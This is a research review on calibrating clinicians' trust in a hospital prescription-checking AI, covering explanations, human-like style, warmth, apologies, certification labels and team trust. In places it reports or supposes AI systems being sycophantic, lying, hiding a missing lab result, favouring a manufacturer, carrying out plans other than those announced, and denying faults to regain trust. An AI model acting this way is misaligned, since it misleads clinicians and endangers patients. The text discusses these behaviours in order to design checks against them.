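Explanations seem to have played a small part in this success. When teams revised an answer, they cited an explanation as their reason in only 4.4% of cases. They cited agreement between the agents (54.8%) or their own knowledge (35.0%) far more often.

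Gor and colleagues also examined which features of an explanation predicted that the answer was right, and which predicted that players would choose it. The best predictors of a right answer were coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, as rated by a language model. More superficial features, such as quotations and wording similar to the question's, predicted players' choices. Only one feature, whether the explanation cited evidence from the question, was among the six best predictors of both correctness and players' choices. The study was observational, so agents that gave better answers may also have written better explanations.

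### Source links

A source link looks like evidence even to someone who never opens it. In a 2025 experiment with a large sample representative of the US population, Li and Aral found that people trusted AI search answers more when the answers included reference links, even if the links were wrong or the AI had invented them.

People open some links, as the participants given eight medical questions did. But a nurse may see eight verdicts in half an hour and not have time to follow the links from each.

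A linked page may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support it only for other patients, as when a guideline for adults is linked to a verdict about a newborn. Software can detect dead links, but a pharmacist has to judge whether a page supports a verdict. The hospital could have pharmacists check the sources for a sample of verdicts and show the result on the panel, for example "source supports the verdict in 88 of 100 cases checked".

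The panel can also make checking quicker by showing the relevant passage next to the verdict, with its date and the patients it covers. If the label read "Adults with normal kidney function, 2019", the nurse could see at a glance that the passage may not apply to an elderly patient with kidney disease. With only a link, the nurse would have to open the source to find this out.

### Plans and expected outcomes

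If the AI carries out a task with many steps, people may need to know what it is doing before there is an answer to explain. In 2014 Chen and colleagues proposed a model for such displays, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. It draws on an account of situation awareness in which a person perceives what is happening, understands it and anticipates what will happen next. The display supports each of these with a level of information. The ward's AI might show the following while it drafts a patient's medication list for discharge:

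| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goal and current action | "Drafting the discharge list: 6 of 9 medicines checked" |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "Antibiotic left out because the course ends today" |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | "List ready by 4 pm, unless the missing kidney result changes a dose" |

In 2016 Mercado and colleagues tested the effect of adding these levels. Participants directed unmanned vehicles with help from a simulated agent, which recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. Outside information, such as the commander's intentions, made the first choice wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants worked with level 1 alone, with levels 1 and 2, and with all three.

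As the researchers added levels, participants used the agent correctly more often and trusted it more. Their workload and response times did not increase. The added levels made the agent more useful, because people could compare its reasoning with information it had not considered. The higher trust was therefore not necessarily over-trust, even though the agent's recommendations were wrong equally often at every level. The experiment cannot show whether trust rose by the right amount.

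Showing more reasoning does not always help. In another 2016 experiment, Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy with advice from a simulated route planner that was right about two-thirds of the time. Participants who saw the planner's reasoning performed better and accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw none. But when the display added more detail to the reasoning, performance fell and participants accepted more wrong suggestions.

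Both experiments used simulated agents, which behave more predictably than agents based on language models. A language-model agent may announce one plan and carry out another. But a plan is easy to compare with what happened afterwards, unlike a description of the agent's reasoning. The hospital could log the AI's actions and count how often it skipped an announced step or took an unannounced one. If the panel lists "check allergies" as a step, it should mark the step complete only when the log shows that the AI opened the allergy record.

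### What the meta-analyses found

Individual experiments disagree, so Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, averaged the results of 33 studies of classification tasks. He measured effects in standard deviations to make different tasks comparable. People with an AI and its explanations did better than people without any AI, by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of this benefit came from the AI's answers, as explanations added 0.09 compared with an AI that gave only answers. On the beer reviews of Bansal and colleagues, where a standard deviation was 5 to 6 percentage points, 0.09 would be about half a percentage point of accuracy.

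Even this small benefit may be overestimated. The effect of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in studies with a low risk, where it could easily be due to chance. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag measured accuracy, which could also miss cases in which explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong.

Explanations seem to affect trust more than accuracy. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies, mostly of AI systems that do not generate text, and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. They call this correlation moderate in one place and weak in another. It accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust, but by a standard conversion it corresponds to a difference of about 0.39 standard deviations, around four times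 the effect that Haag found on accuracy.

This comparison is rough because the two meta-analyses cover different studies. Many of the trust studies used questionnaires, and people who like a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly. Still, if explanations raise trust more than they improve decisions, a designer who judges explanations by trust ratings will overestimate their value. The correlation also doesn't show whether the people who trusted an AI more had good reason to.

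A third meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), compared human-AI teams with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. According to Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, it covered 74 studies and found that the teams did worse on average. Neither explanations nor confidence scores changed this.

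### When an explanation helps people find errors

Explanations are most likely to help when they point to evidence people can see for themselves. In the quiz matches, explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. On the ward, an explanation could likewise name the laboratory result, its date and the limit it exceeds. A nurse can't check "This prescription appears unsafe based on a comprehensive review" because it cites no specific evidence. Checking the evidence also has to take much less time than assessing the prescription from the beginning, or a busy nurse won't do either.

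The person must know something that can expose the error. When the AI was wrong, explanations of its answers raised accuracy by 5% on the book reviews but not on the other two tasks. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious to them. Koch cites a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations that showed how a person's reasoning differed from the AI's improved people's decisions about when to delegate. The panel might therefore show which facts the AI used and which it lacked, such as a note the doctor wrote an hour ago.

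People also need feedback on whether they were right. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 74 studies and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers as they worked. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, they did better by 0.30, although this estimate is uncertain and the true difference could be zero.

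No study in the reanalysis varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned the correct answer after every question and outperformed the AI with or without explanations. Feedback may therefore help people even if explanations do not. The ward could provide feedback by having a pharmacist review a sample of verdicts each week and show the staff which explanations accompanied the wrong ones.

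Finally, people must be able to tell the explanations of wrong verdicts from those of right ones. The designer can test this before the trial by asking several pharmacists to read 100 explanations alongside the patients' records, without a time limit, and mark the verdicts they believe are wrong. If the pharmacists cannot find the errors, a nurse with eleven patients waiting will not find them either, and the explanations will mainly make the wrong verdicts more convincing.

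## Showing goodwill and integrity

An explanation can help the nurse judge the conclusion of the ward's AI, but it does not show whose interests the AI serves or whether it follows rules he would accept. Designers try to signal benevolence and integrity with cues such as a friendly voice, an apology or a certification mark.

These signals rely on people's habit of reading a warm manner in each other as a sign of good intentions and a competent manner as a sign of ability. According to *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), people read human-like AI the same way. In *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023) found that perceived warmth and competence both predicted how receptive people were to AI teammates. A supplier therefore has good reason to make its AI seem warm as well as competent.

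Integrity and benevolence are harder to check than ability. Integrity shows mainly when a principle conflicts with somebody's interest, which may be rare. Suppose the AI favours one manufacturer, but this changes its verdict on only one prescription in 500. A nurse who handles 50 prescriptions a day would see such a case about once every ten working days, and nothing about it would look unusual. Benevolence is even harder to check because it depends on what the supplier and the hospital intend.

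It helps to ask of each signal whether it would look different if the AI were less trustworthy. Bayes' rule makes the question precise:

odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal if trustworthy) / P(signal if untrustworthy)

Suppose the odds that an AI deserves trust start out even, and 90% of trustworthy AIs have a friendly voice. If 90% of untrustworthy AIs have one too, the ratio of the two percentages is 1, so hearing the voice leaves the odds even. Any trust the voice adds then has no basis in the AI's trustworthiness.

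### Human-like appearance and language

A designer can make an AI seem human with a name, a face, a voice or sentences that begin with "I". *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human agent, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like agents fell less, especially when people were more uncertain.

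The researchers call this "trust resilience", but trust ought to fall when advice is getting worse. Resilience is useful only if people would otherwise overreact to a few errors, and it can do harm by keeping them following an adviser that has become useless.

The effect may also be less general than it seemed. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) repeated the test with 60 people who guessed the meanings of foreign words. A human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer recommended answers, and their reliability fell from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently across the agents, but the researchers found little evidence that it was resilient for any of them.

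A human-like manner might even make errors more damaging. Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* cites a 2026 *Science Robotics* study by Topoglu and colleagues, which press coverage presented as evidence that a humanoid robot's expressiveness may backfire when the robot errs. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could more human AI undermine trust* offers a possible reason: the more an AI seems to act on its own, the more its failure feels like betrayal. If so, people could lose too much trust after one mistake, which is no better calibrated than losing almost none.

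In the doctoral thesis *Human or Machine?*, Bailey (2025) varied human-likeness and reliability together. About 40 participants had to identify places from Google Earth pictures within 90 seconds. A human teammate and an AI usually suggested different places, and the participant made the final decision. The researchers prepared both teammates' answers in advance and wrote the AI's in either a more human-like or a less human-like style. After each picture, participants rated which teammate had influenced them more, from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI), and then learned the correct answer.

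| Average influence of the AI | Less reliable AI | More reliable AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less human-like style | 61.5 | 76.8 | 15.3 |
| More human-like style | 65.2 | 68.8 | 3.6 |

The reliable AI clearly had more influence than the less reliable one only when the AI's style was less human-like. With the human-like style, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Ratings of the AI's performance followed the same pattern, with a gap of about 12 points in the less human-like style and 2 in the human-like style. Bailey concludes that the human-like AI seemed to perform better, but the reliable AI's average rating was lower with the human-like style (79) than with the less human-like one (87).

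The experiment was small, and its measures gave mixed results. The AI's reliability significantly affected how participants rated their trust in it at the end, but its style did not. Still, the result suggests a risk that a human-like style makes people less sensitive to how good an AI is, even if it hardly changes how much they trust it overall. A comparison of average trust would miss this effect.

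### Emojis and displays of emotion

Emojis are an easy way to add emotion to written messages. In a workshop paper, Bailey, Gancz and Pollick (2023) argued that presenting an AI's output in a more human-friendly way, with elements of social intelligence, could help people calibrate their trust. In a thesis, Bailey tested about 40 people on the same kind of location task. The AI was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other, while the human teammate was right 30% of the time. ChatGPT had written the AI's answers beforehand. Each participant saw ten answers with face emojis, ten with icons such as flags, and ten without emojis.

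| Average trust in the AI, out of 100 | Face emojis | Icons | No emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 90% of the time | 64.6 | 64.7 | 63.4 |
| AI right 60% of the time | 64.7 | 66.0 | 65.4 |

Emojis made no significant difference to trust, but neither did the AI's reliability, even though participants saw the correct answer every time. Because trust did not follow performance even without emojis, the experiment cannot show whether emojis would weaken the link between the two. In a longer questionnaire after each block of ten, participants trusted the less reliable AI more. Bailey suggests that publicity about ChatGPT's limitations may have made a fallible AI seem more familiar.

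Emojis did make the AI more likeable, and they raised ratings of its performance by a few points even though its accuracy was the same with or without them.

In *What You Say vs What You Do*, AI teammates' displays of emotion increased trust and improved people's mood. Participants also wanted more intense emotions to reduce the perceived risk of the AI's behaviour. On the ward, a cheerful message beside a risky dose could make the dose seem safer than it is.

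### Warm tone

Making a language model warmer may change its answers as well as their wording. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) describes five models trained to respond more warmly. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks that included medical advice and conspiracy theories. They also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, particularly when the users expressed sadness. The warmer versions scored about the same as the originals on standard benchmarks, so a buyer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

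If training for warmth makes models less accurate, a warm tone is weak evidence against an AI's ability, yet people tend to take it as a reason to trust the AI. This need not apply to every friendly system, because a designer can add polite wording around a model's verdicts without retraining the model, and can then check that the verdicts are unchanged.

People may not notice the downside of agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with language models. Participants placed more trust in models that took their side and rated those models' answers as better, although these models left them less willing to repair the conflict. Prescriptions differ from personal conflicts, but a doctor may also prefer an AI that approves her doses. The hospital could test whether its AI gives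 in to doctors by submitting several wrong prescriptions twice each, once with a note that the doctor is certain and once without, and counting how often the verdict changes.

### Explanations that refer to honesty and fairness

An AI can also show integrity in its explanations. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (2024), Mehrotra and colleagues asked 160 people to estimate the calories in plates of food with help from a pre-2025 AI agent. The agent's explanations emphasised one of three aspects of integrity: honesty about what it could do, transparency about how it reached its decision, or fairness, which meant stating possible biases in its data or algorithm.

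Trust grew and recovered best with the explanations that emphasised honesty. But participants' trust was appropriate more often with those about bias.

A statement about bias can help by showing people when to be careful. A nurse who reads "My data included few newborns" can tell that verdicts on newborns need checking. The supplier would have to change that statement if it added more newborns to the data, whereas "I treat all patients fairly" would stay the same whatever the data contained. The hospital should still compare the statement about newborns with the training records.

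Explaining an action that looks like misconduct is riskier, at least for a designer who wants high trust. In an online experiment with 156 people, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues described teammates who disobeyed an order or lied (*I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain*, 2024). An explanation raised trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed, but lowered it in one that had lied.

An AI on the ward should disclose its lies, even though it would score better on the usual measure by explaining only its disobedience. If it has hidden a missing laboratory result, clinicians need to know, and a fall in trust is probably the right response. The rise in trust after an AI explains its disobedience needs the same scrutiny, since a plausible reason for ignoring an order may still be a bad one. The panel could show the order, the rule the AI applied instead, and a button to reverse the action.

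### Apologies and other trust repair

After a missed error, the panel might display an apology, an explanation, a promise to do better or a denial of responsibility. Researchers call these responses trust repair. In the experiments on deteriorating advice, de Visser and colleagues found that human-like repair largely erased the differences between the agents. A designer can therefore get much of the supposed benefit of a human-like agent from a few sentences on a plain screen. Those sentences also bring the risk that trust stays high while the AI is getting worse.

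In research on people, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues found in 2004 that an apology repaired trust better than a denial after a failure of competence, but a denial worked better after a failure of integrity. This is another reason for caution, because the response that restores the most trust may be dishonest. An AI that really had favoured a manufacturer, for example, could regain more trust by denying it than by apologising.

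A language model that apologises for an error will not improve unless its developers retrain it, change its instructions or give it a record of past errors. Without such a change, the promise "I will be more careful next time" is false. The panel could instead show a claim the hospital can test, such as "The missing kidney results caused this error, and the system now blocks verdicts without them." It should show this only after the test succeeds.

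A single apology reads the same from a good AI and a bad one, but a bad AI may apologise more often. If every missed error led to an apology, an AI that catches 84 of every 100 errors would apologise 16 times, and one that catches 70 would apologise 30 times. Clinicians could learn from this difference, but few will keep count, so a line such as "5 missed errors in 100 prescriptions rechecked this month, 2 last month" would serve them better. Someone still has to find the missed errors, since an AI cannot count an error or apologise for it until it learns of it.

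Trust can also recover with time. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* describes teams of two people and a simulated AI teammate that did something ethical or unethical in each of three missions. Unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust, but trust in the AI returned to its first-mission level by the third mission. A trial of whether apologies restore trust therefore needs a control group that receives no apology, or the designer may credit the apology with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

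It is better to ask whether trust should recover at all. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) treat repair as one part of managing trust. Their framework concerns robots in dangerous places such as search-and-rescue sites. A system may also lower people's trust when its abilities no longer fit the task, or hand over control so that the task requires less trust. The ward's panel could remind the nurse of the AI's record after one miss in a month of good results. But if an update doubled the misses, the panel should warn him and send more prescriptions to the pharmacist.

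### Certification labels

Unlike a warm voice, a certification label comes from an outsider who can withhold it. The label may also have the most influence when a team is new. Webb and Hunt count certifications among the "imported information" that people bring to a team before they have any experience with its members.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues studied how the public responds to these labels, using 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. In the survey, which described AI systems in low-stakes and high-stakes situations, a label increased both trust and willingness to use the AI, and the effect was stronger when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about the AI's performance were harder to address.

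Participants judged descriptions and never worked with the systems, so the survey cannot show whether labels calibrate trust. That depends on what the certifier tests and how many bad systems fail, as it does for warranted and expensive cues in general. With even odds at the start and invented pass rates, Bayes' rule gives:

| Certifier | Trustworthy AIs that pass | Untrustworthy AIs that pass | Chance that a certified AI is trustworthy |
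|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Lenient | 95% | 80% | 54% |

The two marks could look equally official on the panel. A nurse who knows nothing about the pass rates may trust them equally, and will then trust the lenient mark too much, the strict one too little, or both.

The panel could show the scope and date of the certification beside the mark, for example "Dosing errors in adults, version 3.2, tested May 2026", and remove the mark automatically when a new version is installed. Then, if version 3.3 is worse, the panel will no longer show the mark given to version 3.2.

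### When the AI displays its trust in people

An AI that divides work among team members may need to estimate how much it can depend on each of them. Researchers call this estimate artificial trust, though it is a calculation rather than an attitude like the nurse's trust. Showing the estimate could make the AI's decisions easier to understand and might suggest good faith, as when a colleague is open about what they expect of others.

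Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) tested such displays at Delft University of Technology in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* In their simulated rescue mission, 120 people each worked with a virtual robot to clear obstacles and save six victims in ten minutes. The robot kept separate estimates for searching, clearing and rescuing:

artificial trust = estimated competence + estimated willingness

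Both parts started at zero, and the total could range from −1 to 1. Each relevant action changed the parts by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. For example, a false report about a critically injured victim lowered both by 0.4. The willingness estimate also included an assumption that people prefer easier tasks. The robot relied on a person for a task only if it had seen enough consistent behaviour and the total was above a threshold.

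One group got no information about these estimates. Four groups saw them with explanations, as text or charts, either during the work or in occasional summaries. Average trust in the robot was 3.66 out of 5 in the group without the information and 4.09 to 4.24 in the groups with explanations. Average satisfaction was 3.79 without the information and 4.28 to 4.51 with explanations. A sixth group saw only a live bar chart with colours and emoticons, which did not significantly increase trust or satisfaction.

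The chart may still have changed what people did. The robot estimated participants' competence at 0.80 with the chart and 0.66 without any display. Two of the explained versions had similar results. Participants may have worked better, or they may have learned what raised the robot's trust, such as announcing which area they would search. On the ward, a similar score might lead the nurse to click "checked" more often without checking more carefully.

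The robot worked the same way in every group, so the experiment does not show that trust became better calibrated. Some of the increase in trust may have been reasonable, because people who understand how a robot makes decisions can work with it more easily. The experiment hardly tested displays of distrust, because the robot consistently rated people highly. Participants came from the researchers' personal networks, most had a background in computer science, and different students built the different displays, so the results cannot show which format is best.

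Displays of distrust would be the hardest part on a real ward. In one message, the robot accused a person of lying when a reported victim was not there, although the person could have made a mistake. A nurse who received such a message after mistyping a bed number would have good reason to resent it. He could also spot some errors in the AI's estimate because he knows something about his own work, an advantage that other signals of goodwill do not offer. The panel should show him the events behind the estimate and let him correct them before anyone else sees the estimate.

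### The case for social signals

Schmutz, Outland and colleagues report in *AI-teaming*, a review of research on human-AI teams, that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust. If clinicians avoid a trustworthy AI, a friendly manner might persuade them to try it. Friendliness could also make them more willing to ask the AI questions or report its mistakes, which evidence of its accuracy alone may not do.

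This is a good argument for a team that under-trusts its AI, but a warm voice can also raise trust that is already too high. The nurse, for example, expects the AI to catch 84% of all errors, although the true rates are 98% for adults and 70% for children. If the voice raises his expectation to 90%, his estimate will be off by 8 points instead of 14 for adults, but by 20 instead of 14 for children. Schmutz and colleagues also report that people tend to overestimate an AI teammate at first, and a charming introduction would presumably make that worse.

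An AI can improve coordination without seeming caring. The message "I'm waiting for the kidney result and will finish by 3 pm" is polite, helps the nurse plan his work, and can be proved false if the AI doesn't finish on time. A designer who still wants a warmer panel can test it as Bailey tested human-likeness, with a reliable and an unreliable version of the AI, each with and without the social signal. If clinicians are worse at telling the reliable version from the unreliable one when the signal is present, the designer should remove it, even if the clinicians like it.

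## From one member's trust in the AI to trust in the team

Comparing a reliable and an unreliable version of the AI shows how one clinician responds to the panel. On the ward, the nurse also sees how the doctor responds, and the patient's safety depends on both of them. If the panel shows a low score and the doctor accepts the AI's verdict without checking it, the nurse may trust the doctor less without changing his own opinion of the AI. A display about the AI can therefore change team trust (the members' shared trust in the whole team) without changing anyone's trust in the AI.

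### Whom each member has to trust

Ulfert and colleagues propose that members of a human-AI team develop trust in individual members, in pairs and in the team as a whole. People judge the AI systems, and the AI systems calculate how much they can depend on people and on each other.

Their example is a team of two people and two AI systems. The ward would have such a team if it added a second AI to draft medication lists for discharge. The four members form six pairs: the doctor and the nurse, the two AI systems, and four pairs of one person and one AI. Each pair involves two one-way judgements, which makes twelve in total.

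| Who judges whom | Judgements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People judge AI systems | 4 | The nurse decides how far to trust the prescription checker |
| AI systems judge people | 4 | The second AI estimates whether the nurse can take on another task after a night shift |
| People judge each other | 2 | The nurse considers how carefully the doctor checks verdicts |
| AI systems judge each other | 2 | The second AI decides whether to use the checker's verdict |

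A panel about the AI systems directly affects only the four judgements in the first row. It can affect the others indirectly, for example when the doctor ignores a low score in front of the nurse.

In this framework, trust always consists of two beliefs. One is about trustworthiness, such as the nurse's belief that the checker catches most dosing errors. The other is about the trust relationship, such as his belief that the doctor trusts the checker. The nurse may think highly of both the doctor and the checker but little of them as a pair, because the doctor dismisses every warning without reading it. Ulfert and colleagues expect that members' beliefs about pairs they don't belong to, such as the nurse's belief about the doctor and the checker, also influence team trust. Lee and See's meta trust is a belief of the same kind.

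In a team of four, each member has ten views, covering the three other members, the six pairs and the whole team. That makes 40 views and 80 beliefs in total, far too many for a questionnaire. For the original ward with one AI, it would be enough to ask how well the other clinician works with the AI, in addition to the trial's ratings of the AI, the other clinician and the team. The answer could show that the nurse has stopped checking because he believes the doctor is checking.

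Ulfert and colleagues say team members must display their trustworthiness in a way others can understand, and this applies to people as well as AI systems. According to the research they cite, an AI can estimate another member's trustworthiness from direct experience, recommendations and reputation. Centeio Jorge explores possible cues for such estimates in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* On the ward, a doctor who overrules the AI's verdict could select a reason, such as "specialist advised this dose". Otherwise, the AI might count a sound decision against her.

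The framework is theoretical and covers only how trust begins, not how it changes over time. Ulfert and colleagues do not say how much each relationship contributes to team trust. They suggest that members' abilities may add up, while differences in integrity or benevolence may harm team trust. If so, an accurate AI could make up for an inexperienced nurse, but not for a dishonest supplier. Most of their propositions define trust rather than predict anything. Researchers can most directly test the propositions that trust in individuals and in pairs affects trust in the team.

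### From trust in a teammate to trust in the team

In *Would you trust an AI team member?*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) tested part of this account in two preregistered experiments. Teams of students designed a fitness app by text chat. Each member had information the others lacked, so they had to share it to choose the right functions. In about half of the teams, the researchers introduced the software developer as an AI.

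The "AI" was another student, who followed rules such as sticking to the facts and avoiding emotions. Software developers in the all-human teams followed the same rules, so the main difference was the label. The researchers used a person because AI systems at the time could not converse naturally enough. Language models have since become much better at this, but the experiments still show how people respond to believing that a teammate is an AI, though not how they respond to an AI's performance or to a display of it.

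The first experiment involved 247 teams of two. Georganta and Ulfert estimated how the label affected trust in the developer by way of perceived trustworthiness:

−0.19 × 0.69 ≈ −0.13

The designers, who were the developers' teammates, rated a developer labeled "AI" 0.19 points less trustworthy on a five-point scale. Each additional point of perceived trustworthiness was associated with 0.69 points more trust in the developer. The label therefore lowered trust by 0.13 points through its effect on perceived trustworthiness. The researchers had also expected people to trust the AI less because it seemed less similar to them, but that effect was not significant.

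The evidence for the first route is weak. The route's 95% interval in the results table runs from −0.261 to −0.004, barely excluding zero. The simple correlation between the label and perceived trustworthiness was only 0.01, which fits poorly with the model's estimate. Developers who played the AI also trusted their partners less than developers in human teams did (3.57 against 3.85), although they must have known their partners were human. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the pairs talked to each other, or from the role itself.

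The second experiment involved 106 teams of three, with a marketing expert as the additional member. The label did not significantly affect team trust through trust in teammates. The ratings below come from the developers' teammates. Cognitive trust is based on competence and reliability, and affective trust on emotional ties.

| Average rating | Two members, one "AI" | Two members, both human | Three members, one "AI" | Three members, all human |
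|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust in the developer, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.93 | 3.95 |
| Affective trust in the developer, out of 5 | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.21 | 3.44 |
| Identification with the team, out of 7 | 4.66 | 5.23 | 5.30 | 5.28 |

Only the differences in cognitive trust and identification in the two-member teams were significant. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that someone whose only teammate is an AI may find it hard to see the pair as a group, while a team that includes another person may feel more ordinary. They also think that people may not have been aware enough that their teammate was an AI, because they interacted with it by text chat and it had no voice or body.

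Another possibility is that team size made no difference. The second experiment had fewer than half as many teams as the first and could have missed a small effect. The gap in affective trust was larger in the three-member teams (0.23 against 0.11), though neither gap was significant. No experiment included both team sizes, and part of the second sample came from another university.

Georganta and Ulfert also explored whether perceived trustworthiness was linked to team trust through trust between members in the three-member teams. Members who seemed more trustworthy received more trust from their teammates, and teams with more trust between members had more team trust. But the indirect link was weak, with one point more perceived trustworthiness going with only 0.07 points more team trust. Georganta and Ulfert did not vary perceived trustworthiness, so a third factor, such as a pleasant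 chat at the start, could have raised all three ratings.

Team trust was also hardly shared in the sense the definition requires. The two raters in each team gave similar scores, but most people gave high ratings, and scores from the same team were not reliably closer than scores from different teams. If everyone in the hospital gave a 4, a 4 from both the doctor and the nurse on the ward would be weak evidence of shared trust.

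*My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) describes a separate online experiment in which 127 people imagined that a new data analyst was joining their publishing team. The profile they read was the same whether the analyst was a person or an AI. Participants considered the AI less trustworthy and had less affective trust in it, but cognitive trust and how they said they would work with the analyst did not differ between the two. In the two-member fitness-app teams, cognitive trust had differed instead. A written profile may be enough to establish that a new AI is competent, while working with it lets people compare it with their expectations. The two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

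Georganta and Ulfert recommend emphasising what people and their AI teammates have in common, but this would raise trust in a poor AI as well as in a good one.

### How trust and distrust spread

The nurse can form an opinion of the AI without using it, by watching the doctor or listening to her. *TIP* (2023) proposes a mathematical model for teams of several people and several robots, in which trust in a robot depends on both a person's own experience and their teammates' experience. One can express the idea in a simpler form:

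new expectation = own expectation + w × (teammate's expectation − own expectation)

Here w is the weight the person gives to the teammate's opinion. Suppose the nurse expects the AI to be right 60% of the time and the doctor expects 90%. If the nurse respects the doctor's judgement and w is 0.5, his expectation rises to 75%. If he thinks little of her judgement and w is 0.1, his expectation rises only to 63%.

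Two studies in *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) support the idea that how much weight people give a teammate's trust in an AI depends on the teammate. One was an online experiment about an AI without a body, and the other observed how people behaved towards a physically embodied AI when money was at stake. In both, participants trusted the AI more when a human teammate trusted it more, but this relationship disappeared when they considered the teammate less trustworthy.

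Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams and reached a similar conclusion. A trusted teammate, human or AI, could help spread trust or distrust of an AI by expressing an opinion of it. On the ward, the second AI might label its lists "doses confirmed by the prescription checker", which would lend the checker's reputation to the lists and could make the checker look more authoritative too.

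Distrust of an AI may spread more easily than trust, both within teams and between them. Duan et al. found this pattern in a laboratory experiment with 40 participants, in which two linked teams, each with two people and one AI, flew simulated reconnaissance missions. Within a team, people formed opinions by interacting directly with the AI, but between teams they were more vulnerable to negative word of mouth. They also favoured their own team when deciding whom to trust.

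The study had so few participants that its result needs to be replicated, and it doesn't show whether the spread of distrust is good or bad for a hospital. A nurse on the next ward should hear quickly if the AI has begun to miss allergies, but believing a colleague's complaint about a fault that the supplier has already fixed will cause under-trust. The panel could help by showing the current record beside a reported problem, such as "Missed allergies: 4 of 50 test cases in version 3.2, 0 of 50 in version 3.3". A trial could test this by passing the same complaint to clinicians whose version has the fault and to clinicians whose version doesn't. If the panel helps, distrust should spread in the first group and fade in the second.

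How people talk is not a reliable guide to how far trust has spread. In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 people played a resource allocation game with an AI and a teammate trained to express high, neutral or low trust. The researchers associate lower trust with more mirroring of words, which they interpret as a response to uncertainty. A nurse who repeats a doctor's phrases about an AI, for example, may be less sure of it than he sounds.

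Trust that passes from one clinician to another is useful only if it brings new evidence. Suppose the panel correctly shows that a verdict has a 90% probability of being right (odds of 9 to 1). The doctor accepts the verdict, and the nurse assumes the doctor checked it. If a doctor who checks accepts 95% of right verdicts and 30% of wrong ones, her acceptance raises the odds to 28.5 to 1, or about 97%. But if she looked only at the same panel and accepts every verdict marked 90%, the probability is still 90%, and the nurse would think the risk of error was a third of what it is.

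The panel could prevent this by showing what the doctor had checked, for example "accepted after opening today's kidney result" instead of just "accepted". This would display a person's trustworthiness, as Ulfert and colleagues' framework requires. The panel should record only what the next person needs to know, or staff may see it as surveillance.

### The missing experiments on displays

The studies of spreading trust and the fitness-app experiments concern teammates' opinions and labels, not trustworthiness displays. Few experiments have varied a display and measured trust in the whole team. Ulfert and colleagues found 186 articles published between 2000 and 2021, but only four addressed mutual or team trust in human-AI teams. Two of the four were experiments, and one of these measured only a person's trust in another member. The other, by Correia and colleagues in 2018, used card-playing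 robots. People reported more trust in their team when their robot partner expressed emotions about the team than when it expressed emotions about itself. Like other social signals, these emotions are not evidence of how well the robot plays.

In 2025, *The Impact of AI on Team Cooperation*, the registration of a trial with teams playing the card game Guandan, still noted a lack of direct evidence on how AI changes the way trust forms among team members.

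For most displays, a designer can therefore only infer an effect on team trust by combining single-user experiments, which show how a display changes one person's view of the AI, with the fitness-app experiment, which suggests how such views relate to team trust. If a display raised perceived trustworthiness by half a point, team trust would rise by only 0.035 points out of 5, based on the estimate of 0.07. A trial on one ward could not detect a change that small. The real effect could also be larger, since a display may change how members work together as well as what they think of each other.

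### Groups that decide with an AI

Two people are not necessarily more likely than one to catch an AI's mistakes, even though either can object. In a 2023 experiment by Chiang and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, groups relied on a machine-learning model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong recommendation. Discussion may therefore help people defend a correct objection without making them more likely to raise one.

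This was an older, specialised model. The quiz teams that Gor and colleagues studied in 2026 used language-model agents much more successfully. The players knew the subject, soon learned the right answers and could mute an agent that performed badly. Clinicians also know their subject, but they often can't find out the right answer soon afterwards or mute the AI.

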